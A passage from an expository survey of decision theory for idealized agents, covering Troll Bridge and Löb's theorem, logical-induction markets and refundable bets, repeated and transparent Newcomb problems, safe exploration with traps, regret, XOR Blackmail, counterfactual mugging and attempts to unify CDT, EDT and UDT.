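This blocks the step from "PA proves E" to "the agent would cross only for a bad reason". The agent would cross because it expected to gain, and the troll doesn't object to that reason. A proof of E would therefore no longer guarantee E, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since the argument produces no proof of E, nothing lowers the conditional expectation to −10, and the two expectations never differ in reality.

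Stephen Casper had described the same solution in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), and defended it at more length in *Pitfalls with Proofs*. He compares it to the way an agent protects itself in the five-and-ten problem, by being willing to act contrary to a proof about what it will do. In both cases the agent commits to doing something absurd in a particular situation, and the commitment prevents that situation from arising. Casper concludes that the agent has to tolerate contradictions only inside hypotheticals, where they do no harm.

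Demski's example relies on a coincidence, because he simply stipulates that the two sets of expectations match. A full theory has to explain why they would. He calls the theory he wants *restrictive*, and it has to meet two demands:

- Its constraints on counterfactuals must be strong enough that, where the agent gets good feedback, the counterfactual expectations it eventually learns come into line with the conditional expectations it eventually learns.
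- The constraints must not force the two to be equal at all times. In particular, a proof of "if B then A" must not by itself establish C(A|B), the counterfactual that A would be the case if B were.

The first demand rules out the permissive theory, which lets the two differ indefinitely. The second rules out the inferential theory, which makes an agent accept whatever it can prove about an action. The agreement has to come from experience. When Demski proposed the theory, he hadn't yet constructed a version that met both demands.

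### Can the troll punish the gap?

The circular argument works again if the troll changes its rule and blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing differ. If PA proved E, the conditional expectation would be −10, and the agent would cross only if its counterfactual expectation were above 0. So if the agent crossed, the two would differ and the troll would blow up the bridge, which would make E true.

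Demski replies that this troll punishes anyone who decides differently from EDT. Since EDT doesn't cross, obviously nobody should, and the problem fails his second test. This is convincing for the agents he has in mind, whose conditional expectations respect every proof. But an agent that took proofs less seriously could keep both expectations at +10 even if PA proved E, so it could cross without any gap for the troll to punish. The problem therefore isn't impossible for every agent, but Demski would consider the agent that crosses worse at forming beliefs.

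A commenter on the 2019 post argued that the troll is justified in punishing the gap. Under Demski's own rule, a reason is bad if the theory's defenders would recognise it as bad. The commenter argued that these defenders want counterfactuals to line up with reality, so they should object to an agent that has proved that crossing yields −10 and still expects to gain by crossing. Demski answers that "lining up with reality" means predicting what happens when the agent takes the action. If the agent has crossed many similar bridges and gained 10 each time, its counterfactual expectation of +10 has passed that test. At worst, the expectation is logically wrong, and the agent described here would never see the proof that contradicts it.

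This is a good answer for an agent with a record of safe crossings. It is less helpful for an agent at its first bridge, who has no such evidence and can only start out with a favourable belief. Demski also acknowledges that anyone who insists that counterfactuals must follow proofs has to accept that staying is correct, and he thinks any solution requires giving up that principle.

### Moving the problem elsewhere

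One commenter warned Demski against giving counterfactuals rules as rich as those of ordinary proof. The commenter imagined an agent that draws its counterfactuals from a separate formal system, X, and a troll that blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. We can then repeat the six-step proof with X in place of PA. If the proof fails for X because X lacks some rule that PA has, the commenter added, the agent could do all its reasoning without that rule and would not need two kinds of expectation.

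Demski defends the agent by keeping the constraints on counterfactuals very weak, since suppositions about logic may have to violate logic anyway. He concedes that an agent could still learn something like PA for itself and become vulnerable again. In a system based on logical induction, whether this happens could depend on how much money each trader starts with. He says he is only trying to define rationality broadly enough to allow an agent to cross, and has no proposal that would make staying irrational.

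The commenter argued this point with the example of an agent that initially expects −10 from crossing and keeps that expectation. The agent never crosses by choice, so it never tests its belief. If it crossed, it would be exploring, and a troll that punishes exploration would confirm its belief. An agent that crossed because it expected +10 would also find that belief confirmed. Demski prefers the second belief because it leads to better results, but he would like an agent to learn it reliably from repeated crossings instead of needing it from the start.

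### Trusting proofs a little less

An agent can also cross the bridge by trusting logic less. Alex Appel, posting as Diffractor, worked out how this could be done for logical induction in *Passing Troll Bridge*. In this version of the problem, safe crossing is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0, and the troll punishes only exploration. In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader that bets on a proved statement can't lose, so it can buy unlimited shares and outweigh all the other traders. If a proof of "crossing means an explosion" appeared, the market would soon give that statement a high probability, and the agent would cross only when exploring. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, which is the premise Löb's theorem needs.

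Appel therefore limits how many shares a trader can buy at once, based on its budget. He also adds a wealthy trader, the enforcer, that bets on safe crossings and keeps the market's estimate for crossing above 0.505, just over the value of staying. Even if the damaging proof appeared, other traders couldn't immediately overwhelm the enforcer, so the agent would keep crossing. The enforcer can keep betting this way because it pays about 51 cents for shares that nearly always end up worth a dollar. The result depends on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls, and on the agent learning about good and bad crossings without bias. Appel calls the design "horribly hacky" and expects that a proper solution won't need exploration.

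Demski objects that this kind of looseness is unprincipled. A market that is slow to believe its own proofs leaves traders free money. Speeding it up improves its beliefs but makes its decisions much worse, and the theory of belief gives no reason to stop. The objection is fair, but Appel's version seems to give up little. His market is no longer strictly a logical inductor, because some fast traders can exploit its slowness, but he finds that every theorem in the original paper still holds for it.

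A reader of Casper's post suggested a simpler kind of looseness, in which the agent acts on a proof only 99.9% of the time. Casper agreed that this can block the circular argument, though he found it ad hoc. It fails if the troll counts a random lapse as a bad reason to cross, because the lapse is then no different from forced exploration. A small doubt about the proof itself may not be enough either. Suppose the agent is equally likely to cross or stay, and gives probability 0.999 to E after proving it. The remaining 0.001 must belong to cases where it crosses safely, so given that it crosses, it has a 0.2% chance of safety. Its conditional expectation for crossing is then 0.002 × 10 + 0.998 × (−10) = −9.96, so it still stays.

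The commenter who defended the gap-punishing troll proposed that the agent should stop thinking before it reaches the proof, or rewind its beliefs to an earlier state if it has gone too far. Demski doubts that it could stop in time, because the proof is short and an agent usually has to think for a while before its beliefs are any good. Rewinding also has a problem. Suppose a predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realises this. An agent that realises it and then makes itself forget can still be punished, but no longer knows how to avoid it.

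A more systematic option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to the ability to form self-referential sentences, combined with three common assumptions about knowledge or belief: an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and believes every theorem of its logic. In many standard models of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this about itself. By Löb's theorem, such an agent would know every sentence, including false ones. The paper offers two logics that avoid this result while keeping a plausible account of knowledge and belief.

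A logic of this kind might be the single system Demski's critic was asking for, one without the feature that causes the trouble. But an agent that used it for everything would also lose Löb's theorem in its beliefs, and so perhaps the proofs that let copies of a program cooperate. Demski's proposal keeps beliefs fully constrained by proof and loosens only the connection between proof and choice. He accepts that this still lets an agent be loose with logic, but he hopes it does so in a more principled way.

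## Can an agent learn coherent counterfactuals?

Demski's restrictive theory relies on experience to bring an agent's counterfactual expectations into line with its conditional ones. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he tests this idea on a repeated version of Newcomb's problem. In every round, the small box holds $1, and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the big box if she expects the agent to take only that box. The agent sees its winnings after each round, so we might expect an agent that keeps taking both boxes for $1 to eventually learn that it could get $10.

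### A belief that survives every round

The agent's expectations are prices in a market of traders, as in logical induction. Some traders hold a physical hypothesis, under which the contents of the boxes stay fixed whatever the agent does. Others hold a logical hypothesis, under which the prediction varies with the agent's choice. Let p be the agent's probability of taking one box in the current round.

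| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hypothesis | 10p | 10p + 1 |
| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the physical hypothesis dominates the market at first. It always values taking both boxes at $1 more than taking one, so the agent takes one box only when it wants the information. If the market is nearly certain that the agent will take both, p is close to 0 and each hypothesis values taking both boxes at about $1. The hypotheses differ only in the value they give to taking one box, which the agent doesn't do, so it learns nothing from the round.

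The two hypotheses seem easier to tell apart when the agent is undecided. Suppose the information makes one box look about as good as two, so p is 0.5. On the physical hypothesis, taking one box is then worth $5 and taking both is worth $6. The agent takes one box and gets $10, as the logical hypothesis predicted. Traders who hold the physical hypothesis were wrong by $5, so it seems they should lose money.

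But the agent now knows that it took one box, so p has become 1. On the physical hypothesis, the big box was already full, and taking both would have paid $10 + $1 = $11. On the logical hypothesis, taking both would have paid $1. As in a single round of Newcomb's problem, the agent can never check what taking both would have paid. If it takes both boxes in the next round and gets $1, p becomes 0 and the physical hypothesis also gives $1. Once p is updated on the agent's action, the physical hypothesis fits every result the agent can observe.

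### Bets with a refund

On the permissive theory, "taking both boxes would have paid $11" is still true or false after the agent has taken one box, so traders can keep trading it. Suppose prices follow the physical hypothesis and p is 0.5. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys a claim on the payoff of taking one box for $5 and sells a claim on the payoff of taking both for $6. The market values both claims again after the round.

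A refundable bet works differently. If the agent doesn't take the action in question, the market cancels the bet and returns the stakes.

| Logical trader's gain or loss | Agent takes one box and gets 10 | Agent takes both and gets 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting claim on one box, bought at 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Lasting claim on both boxes, sold at 6 | 6 − 11 = −5 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| **Total with lasting claims** | **0** | **0** |
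| Refundable bet on one box, bought at 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Refund |
| Refundable bet on both boxes, sold at 6 | Refund | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| **Total with refundable bets** | **5** | **5** |

Demski suspected that the logical trader couldn't profit from lasting claims, and asked whether it would lose money or could break even. With equal stakes, it breaks even for every value of p. On the physical hypothesis, the two claims always differ by $1, so they rise and fall together. Any unequal mixture is therefore a bet on what the agent will do. The trader can make money only by predicting the agent's action better than the market does, and that prediction has nothing to do with what the other action would have paid.

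Refundable bets reward the trader for being right about whichever action the agent takes. The trader gains 10(1 − p) dollars if the agent takes one box and 10p dollars if it takes both. The trader's wealth grows until the prices reach $10 and $1, and the agent then takes one box. But the reward depends on the agent being unsure about its action. If p is 0.001, the trader earns one cent in nearly every round.

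A commenter questioned whether the physical hypothesis would survive in a market of lasting claims. Two groups of traders might disagree so widely about the untaken action that the price could be anywhere between their valuations and needn't move after the agent's choice. The logical trader would then lose nothing on that claim and still profit on the other. Demski expected the price to move, because traders who hold the physical hypothesis learn from the agent's action and revise what they will pay. But he said he had only tried and failed to show that the hypothesis would lose out, which is different from proving that it survives.

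### Is the agent being unreasonable?

Eisenstat once argued that the beliefs of such an agent are reasonable. The agent takes one box only to gather information, so it has found the $10 only while experimenting. It may think that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the big box empty if the agent took one box for the money. No experiment can refute this belief, because it is about what happens when the agent isn't experimenting.

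Demski agrees that no agent could escape that situation by learning, but he doubts that this justifies a learning rule that favours the physical hypothesis forever in the ordinary problem. He asks whether a rule that learns to take one box would behave badly if the predictor really did reward only experiments. It might, but the stakes seem to favour it. An agent that wrongly trusted the predictor would take one box for the money, find it empty and be $1 worse off than if it had taken both, but it would immediately have evidence of its mistake. The agent Eisenstat defends gives up $9 in each ordinary round in which it takes both boxes, and it never gets evidence that it would accept.

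### What would a repair cost?

One repair is to add axioms to the permissive theory until the agent favors the logical hypothesis. Demski doesn't propose specific ones, and axioms strong enough to ensure learning might also bring back the problem in Troll Bridge.

He gives more attention to replacing lasting claims with something like refundable bets, which traders can already build out of ordinary shares. To bet on A conditional on B at price c, a trader buys one share of "A and B" and c shares of "not B". The first pays $1 if both are true, and the second returns the stake if B is false. The package costs P(A and B) + c × P(not B). Setting this equal to c gives c = P(A and B) / P(B), the usual formula for conditional probability.

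This price is a problem because, like any conditional probability, it must change in response to proofs. Once someone proves that B implies A, c rises to 1, which is enough to make the circular argument in Troll Bridge work.

Demski therefore wants a conditional bet that traders can't split. In the comments on his post, he sketches a contract that permanently joins the two halves of the package, so that the market doesn't reset its price when a proof appears. Someone who trusts the proof can still bid up the contract on an explosion, but they profit only if the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. If crossings keep going well, the contract stays cheap and the agent keeps crossing. He admits that this sounds like a "huge hack".

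It would also be a radical change to probability theory. As far as Demski has seen, even philosophers who reject this formula as a definition accept it when P(B) is positive, but his contract would break it even then. The agent would probably also need the chicken rule again, because it learns nothing from a bet whose condition never comes true. Demski thinks this needn't bring back the problem at the bridge, since the agent could still cross for a good reason, which is that the contract favours crossing.

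A third drawback is that traders can exploit the market in a new way. Suppose someone has proved that B implies A, but the joined contract on A given B still costs $0.60. A trader can buy the contract and sell the package of separate shares for $1. If B is false, all the stakes are returned and the trader gains nothing. If B is true, A is true too, and the trader keeps $0.40. Demski expects the market to learn in many cases that a proof makes the contract a good bet, which would close the price gap when B often comes true. If B rarely comes true, the gap could stay open for a long time.

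He ends his list of repairs by asking whether there is another option. One commenter later reported a theory of logical counterfactuals that handles Troll Bridge and avoids the Dutch book, but the theory had no account of learning.

### Experiments and traps

Even with a good learning rule, an agent has to try actions to learn about them. Demski wants the agent to explore only for the *value of information*, when what it may learn is worth the expected loss. Consider an agent that can take a $5 or a $10 bill in each round. It is 99% sure that the $10 bill is worthless and assigns a 1% probability to it being worth $10. Trying the $10 bill once costs $5 − 0.01 × $10 = $4.90 on average. If the bill is good, the agent will gain an extra $5 in every later round, so the expected benefit is 0.01 × $5 = $0.05 per later round. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if more than 98 rounds remain afterward.

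Demski conjectures that the two expectations of an agent of this kind will converge. If they keep differing for some action, testing the difference has value, and an agent that cares enough about the future will test it repeatedly. He also sketches how an agent might learn to play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict everything except its random draws. A trader might predict that no choice of odds will do better in the long run than playing each move a third of the time. The agent learns to play this even mixture if the trader does well, and if the trader does badly, the opponent must be letting the agent do better than the even mixture would.

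These hopes require an environment without *traps*, actions whose harm the agent can never undo. Suppose the agent with the two bills also believes there is a 2% chance that taking the $10 bill will end the game for good. The experiment now has an expected cost of 0.02 × $5 = $0.10 for each later round, twice its expected benefit. A longer future doesn't help, because it raises the expected cost of the trap along with the value of the information. Demski would at first accept a theorem about agents that are nearly certain, and correct, that there are no traps. A better theorem would show that an agent explores too little only because it fears traps.

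No learning method can guarantee success without some such assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. It risks ending up in hell if it tries an untested action and missing heaven if it doesn't.

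An agent that explores enough to guarantee learning can destroy or incapacitate itself. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to act optimally in the long run in any environment with computable probabilities. If the true environment doesn't offer near-perfect reward forever, an agent with the stronger form of this guarantee explores so thoroughly that any given event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes so limited that it no longer can. The guarantee still holds, because an agent in a trap may be doing as well as any agent could from there.

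One way for an agent to avoid traps is to ask someone who knows where they are. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) lets a learner hand some decisions to an advisor. For environments with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, she proves a bound on the learner's *regret*, the reward it misses compared with some reference policy, without assuming that traps are absent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an algorithm must either ask its mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. But the agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes. Plaut et al. (2025) extend this result to earning reward in environments with infinitely many states. Their agent asks for help when a situation is unlike anything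 it has seen, and its average reward approaches the mentor's. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states.

Demski suggests that people could also give an agent feedback on its counterfactuals. An agent never sees what an untaken action would have done, but a person might know. Eisenstat's tiling result needs such feedback. Nobody could comment on every option in every decision, so Demski would have people focus on expectations that look very wrong, including those about traps. He notes that people are bad at putting numbers on rewards and worse at judging the whole future, so they might give only upper and lower bounds, or just approve or disapprove. Approval is easier to give, but it leaves the agent less room to use its own model of the world. Feedback also passes on the adviser's views. In the repeated Newcomb problem, a person who favours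 taking both boxes would confirm that taking both would have paid $11.

### Trades that nobody offers

Demski judges hypotheses by the money their traders make, and theories of choice by whether a bookmaker can exploit them. Vanessa Kosoy objected to this standard in the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. She asked why it should matter that a trader could exploit an agent if nobody can make those trades in the agent's actual environment. In her view, the point of good beliefs is to act well, so any standard for beliefs should come from a standard for action.

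Demski agreed that this was a weakness and said he would welcome a formal connection to more practical standards. He added that thinking about Dutch books has been very productive, because it leads to properties that seem desirable for other reasons. He also values that logical induction lets an agent form beliefs by any method, as long as no trader in a certain class can exploit the agent.

Death in Damascus shows how serious Kosoy's objection could be. If travel is free and Death predicts perfectly, the man dies in either city, so his mistaken hope of surviving does him no harm unless someone offers him bets. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the agent that takes both boxes loses out even without a bookmaker, because it gets $1 in a round where it could have had $10. A standard based on action can therefore rule out some incoherent counterfactuals but not all of them. Demski's reply is a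 reasonable defence of a research method, but it doesn't explain why the man in Damascus should care whether his counterfactuals are coherent.

### Can regret replace the Dutch book?

Learning researchers usually judge an agent by its regret. Under a good regret bound, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Regret is measured on the problem the agent actually faces, so this standard avoids Kosoy's objection. It also catches failures that a Dutch book misses, such as an agent that is certain it will take both boxes and so gives the bookmaker nothing to exploit.

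But to calculate regret, we have to decide what the agent would have received if it had acted differently. In the repeated Newcomb problem, this brings back the original dispute.

| | Always takes one box | Always takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reward per round | 10 | 1 |
| Regret if the prediction stays fixed | 11 − 10 = 1 | 0 |
| Regret if the prediction changes with the policy | 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

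Many regret bounds use the first kind of comparison. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which it favors the worst possible policy. Let p be the probability that an agent takes the first of two actions. That action pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes the first action earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. An agent that always takes the second has zero regret but earns 1/4, the lowest reward any policy can get.

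The Dutch book has an advantage here because it counts only money that changes hands. A commenter on Demski's post doubted that any result about optimal learning could help, since every subjective method is optimal by its own starting beliefs. Demski answered that some guarantees mean more than this, and cited *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, in which an agent can reason from partial descriptions of the world. If one of these descriptions is correct, the agent should eventually earn at least as much as the description implies it can. This guarantee compares the agent's reward with a definite amount, so nobody has to determine what reward an action the agent didn't take would have brought.

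### Learning from promises

Oesterheld and colleagues, with Demski among them, base a whole theory of rational choice on a similar comparison. Their agent repeatedly faces a set of options, picks one and receives a reward. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options it turns down. Instead, the agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent also makes its own estimate of what it will get. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

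- On average, its estimates don't exceed its rewards in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must test it repeatedly, and the rewards in those tests must fall further and further short of the promises.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the resulting reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's share adds up without limit over time, so one that runs out of money can eventually compete again.

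We can apply this to the repeated Newcomb problem. (The theory uses rewards between 0 and 1, so we divide the dollar amounts by 11.) Following a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $10 always yields $10. The agent can therefore estimate less than $10 only finitely many times, and since its estimates can't stay above its rewards, it must earn an average of at least $10, which requires taking one box in nearly every round. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises $11 has to bid more than $10 to win but then receives only $1, so its allowance must build up for a long time before it can win again.

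The agent thus avoids the belief that trapped Demski's learner. It never has to decide whether both boxes would have paid $11, because it tests only what happens when it follows the advice to take them. By the same reasoning, the agent avoids some Dutch books. If each round has an option that guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can easily identify that option, it learns to earn at least that much on average. Demski's contract isn't obviously covered, because its trades are spread over two decisions and the theory deals only with the reward from the present one.

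The theory proves less than Demski's programme needs. It has no counterfactual expectations, so it can't show that they come to match conditional ones. It also doesn't require the agent's beliefs to fit together logically, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could. Exploration becomes dangerous again too, because the agent eventually has to press a destructive button if a hypothesis keeps predicting a great reward for pressing it.

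Infra-Bayesian agents handle that danger by choosing the policy whose worst expected result is best when they have no good basis for assigning probabilities, as the buyer with imprecise probabilities does in Adversarial Offer. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a small working version on Newcomb's problem with Demski's payoffs of $1 and $10. If the predictor is right with probability a, always taking one box earns 10a on average and always taking both earns 11 − 10a, so one box is better when a is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly both above and below 0.55. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have learned the logical hypothesis for itself.

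In a second experiment, Aryal and colleagues did make their agent learn. It chose repeatedly between two slot machines that paid out 70% and 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better machine could also inflict a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, 4% of the infra-Bayesian agent's runs ended in catastrophe, compared with 65% for an ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly thought only 1% of worlds were risky. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew this. The infra-Bayesian agent's guarantees are also still weak, because the bounds on its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so it could keep making the same mistake without exceeding them.

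## What does coherence leave undecided?

If an agent learns to keep its counterfactual expectations equal to its conditional ones, this settles its choice in some of the classic problems. In others, two agents that both meet this requirement still choose differently, or they make the same choice even though both would have paid beforehand to avoid making it.

### Who knows more about the choice

In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on how well the agent knows itself. Demski's rule of thumb is that an agent's action is evidence about the prediction only if the predictor has information about the action that the agent lacks.

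Suppose the predictor uses a questionnaire that indicates which choice a person leans towards. Half of all people lean towards one box and half towards both, and 80% of people follow their leaning. The predictor reads the leaning correctly 90% of the time and predicts that the person will follow it. If nothing else connects her prediction to the choice, she is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

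| What the agent knows | Expectation for the opaque box only | Expectation for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its leaning | $740,000 | $261,000 |
| It leans towards one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| It leans towards both | $100,000 | $101,000 |

These are conditional expectations, and coherent counterfactual expectations have to match them for any action the agent might take. So an agent takes one box if it doesn't know its leaning, and both if it does, because it then has better information about its own choice than the predictor has.

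The same constraint applies to theories that were meant to favour one box. Timeless decision theory, the forerunner of functional decision theory, evaluates actions with logical counterfactuals. Demski concluded in 2020 that if the predictor is good but knows less about the choice than the agent does, a follower of this theory must either take both boxes or be open to the Dutch book, a result he called unfortunate.

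*CDT=EDT=UDT* described agreement between the two expectations as in a sense the most boring possible answer, because it would mean that all known approaches were equivalent and there was no hope of a better one. By 2020 the description had changed to "almost" the most boring answer, for a slightly different reason. Decision theory has to say both what the counterfactuals are and how an agent should use them. Agreement answers the first question, but most of the interesting problems belong to the second.

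### A letter about termites

One such problem is XOR Blackmail, which *Termite Dilemma* presents under another name. A greedy but perfectly honest predictor writes to the owner of an apartment building. Her letter says that either the owner will pay her $1,000 or the building already has a terrible termite infestation, but not both. She didn't cause any infestation, and getting rid of one would cost $1,000,000.

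An EDT owner reasons that if it pays, the building has no termites and it loses only $1,000. If it refuses, the building has termites and it loses $1,000,000. It therefore pays. A CDT owner holds the state of the building fixed. If q is its probability of termites, then

- cdt(pay) = −1,000,000q − 1,000
- cdt(refuse) = −1,000,000q

It refuses, because refusing is $1,000 better whatever q is.

Both owners forecast their own results correctly. The EDT owner expects to lose $1,000 and does. The CDT owner knows it will refuse, so it infers from the letter that it has termites, and it is right. In a 2018 post as abramdemski, Demski used the case to show that agents with accurate forecasts can still act differently forever. He wrote that both expect no disaster, but that can't be right for an owner who has the letter and knows it will refuse. If each owner is certain of its choice, neither is open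 to the Dutch book.

To compare the two policies, suppose that 1% of buildings have termites and that the predictor sends the letter whenever it would be true.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | No letter, −$1,000,000 | Letter, −$1,000 | −$10,990 |
| Owner who would refuse | Letter, −$1,000,000 | No letter, $0 | −$10,000 |

Owners who would pay have termites just as often as other owners, and they also give the predictor money. Yet coherence can push an agent towards paying. Suppose an owner who refuses gives even a tiny probability to paying after reading the letter. If the owner did pay, there would be no termites, because the letter is honest, so edt(pay) = −1,000. To avoid the Dutch book, the owner's counterfactual expectation for paying must also be −1,000, which makes paying look far better than refusing. The CDT owner's policy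 is therefore coherent only if the owner gives paying zero probability.

### Two learners at a transparent box

Certainty is harder to avoid in the version of transparent Newcomb that Demski considers in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. There are two glass boxes, a small one that contains $100 and a large one that may contain $1,000. A perfect predictor first simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. The real agent then finds the large box full if the simulated agent took only that box, and empty otherwise.

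Suppose two agents play this game repeatedly, each using a logical inductor's conditional expectations and occasionally exploring at random. In one agent's market, a wealthy trader bets that taking both full boxes would be catastrophic, while in the other's, a wealthy trader bets that it would be wonderful.

| | Agent that expects a catastrophe | Agent that expects a windfall |
|---|---|---|
| Would take, if both boxes were full | Large box only | Both boxes |
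| Usually finds | Both boxes full | Large box empty |
| Usually wins | $1,000 | $100 |

Neither trader ever loses its bet, because someone would have to take both boxes while both were full, and a perfect predictor never lets this happen. Random exploration doesn't help, because the predictor foresees that too. The refundable bets that could help a learner in the repeated Newcomb problem don't work either, because every bet on taking two full boxes is refunded. The two agents can therefore keep making opposite choices forever.

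The agent with the absurd belief earns ten times as much as the agent with the sensible one. Someone who took both full boxes would leave with $1,100, as the second agent thinks, and nothing terrible would happen to them. Coherence gives neither agent a reason to change its beliefs.

The second agent also acquires an odd belief about itself. It sees a full large box only in the rare rounds when exploration is about to make it take that box alone. It therefore becomes almost certain that it takes one box whenever it sees two full ones, although its program normally takes both. It can work out what its program would do in that case, but this knowledge doesn't affect its choice. Adding a chicken rule, which makes the agent reject any action it is almost certain it will take, makes matters worse. If the agent saw two full boxes, it would be almost certain that it would take only one, so the rule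 would make it take both. As a result, it never sees two full boxes.

Demski thought the agent was neglecting useful evidence. It could run its own program on the observation "both boxes are full" to find out what it would do, then compare the answer with what it actually finds. It could then notice that the large box is empty in every round where it would have taken both. The agent would learn the effect of a choice it never gets to make. Demski felt this should lead to a method for learning counterfactuals, but he couldn't turn it into a working algorithm.

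### Before and after the coin toss

No one disputes the counterfactuals in *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid her after tails. The coin has landed tails, and she asks for the money.

Paying now costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. The agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations agree on both figures, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so either agent would have bound itself to pay. Better counterfactuals wouldn't help, because an agent that refuses makes no mistake about what would happen if it paid. It does worse in expectation before the toss because its choice takes the result into account. A UDT agent pays because it chooses the policy that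 has the highest expected value under its prior.

This is why Demski treated counterfactuals and updatelessness as separate subjects. If an agent with coherent expectations did badly in some problem, he looked for a way in which the problem called for updateless reasoning. He put XOR Blackmail in this group. The predictor must work out how the owner would respond to her letter before deciding whether to send it, even if the owner never receives it. In effect, she shows a copy of the owner false evidence. In the original Newcomb problem, by contrast, the copy faces the same situation as the agent. Demski suggested that an agent facing false evidence should either reason updatelessly or doubt its senses.

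The division could be used to excuse any failure of coherent agents as a problem about updatelessness. One test is Demski's condition for EDT to be dynamically consistent, which is that payoffs depend only on the actions an agent actually takes. More exactly, changing the action planned for one observation must not affect the probability of any observation or the payoffs after the others. The agent can then choose the best action for each observation separately.

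Several familiar problems don't meet this condition:

- In counterfactual mugging, the agent's response to tails affects its payoff after heads.
- In transparent Newcomb, its response to two full boxes affects how likely it is to see them.
- In XOR Blackmail, its response to the letter affects whether the letter arrives.
- In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. His behaviour in town therefore affects whether he gets there.

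The original Newcomb problem does meet the condition, because nothing the agent observes before choosing depends on the prediction. If an EDT agent has no better information about itself than the predictor has, it plans to take one box and later does so. A CDT agent is inconsistent even in this problem.

A causalist can define consistency differently, by asking whether the agent would want beforehand to change its later action and nothing else. A CDT agent wouldn't, because changing its action wouldn't change the contents of the opaque box. Demski accepts that CDT is consistent in this sense, but he finds the definition less useful because the same agent would still choose to commit to taking one box.

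### An attempt to unite three theories

In January 2019 Demski proposed that counterfactuals and updatelessness weren't separate subjects. He suspected that they had seemed separate because his theorem about known strategies represented decision problems as Bayesian networks, in which an agent becomes certain of whatever it observes. An agent that sees two full boxes therefore can't consider the possibility that it is the predictor's simulation and the boxes aren't real. Logical inductors have a similar limitation. Once a trader has calculated a digit of π, the market treats the digit as known and can't allow for the possibility that someone running a simulation has tampered with the calculation.

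Jessica Taylor had described a class of problems that allow for such doubts, called *memoryless Cartesian environments*. The agent may have to make a decision several times. It doesn't remember the other occasions, so it has to estimate which one it is in from its current observation alone. It can use the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), which gives a possible world more weight if it contains more occasions on which the agent makes that observation.

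With this assumption, a CDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging. After heads, the predictor has to simulate the agent being told "tails" to find out whether it would pay. An agent that has just been told "tails" could therefore be the real agent after tails or the simulated agent after heads, with equal probability. If it is real, paying costs $100. If it is simulated, paying causes the real agent to receive $10,000. The expected gain is $4,950, the same as UDT's figure. (The simulated agent has to care about the real agent's money.)

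The same kind of doubt helps in transparent Newcomb. When an agent that expects to take only the large box sees two full boxes, it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real player. If it takes only the large box, the real player gets $1,000 in either case. Taking both gets the real player $100 if the agent is the simulation and $1,100 if it is real, an average of $600. The agent therefore takes only the large box, without needing a false belief about a catastrophe.

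Caspar Oesterheld found a similar result for EDT using the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), under which the agent divides the probability of each possible history equally among the occasions in it. Demski therefore suggested that CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA, and UDT were equivalent.

Wei Dai, who originated UDT, replied with a version of the *absent-minded driver* problem. A driver passes two identical exits, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and continuing past both is worth 2, so he should always continue. But suppose he follows CDT with SIA and expects to always exit. He then knows he is at the first exit, since he would never reach the second. If he continued now, he would leave at the next exit and get 0, so he leaves here and gets 1.

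If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is

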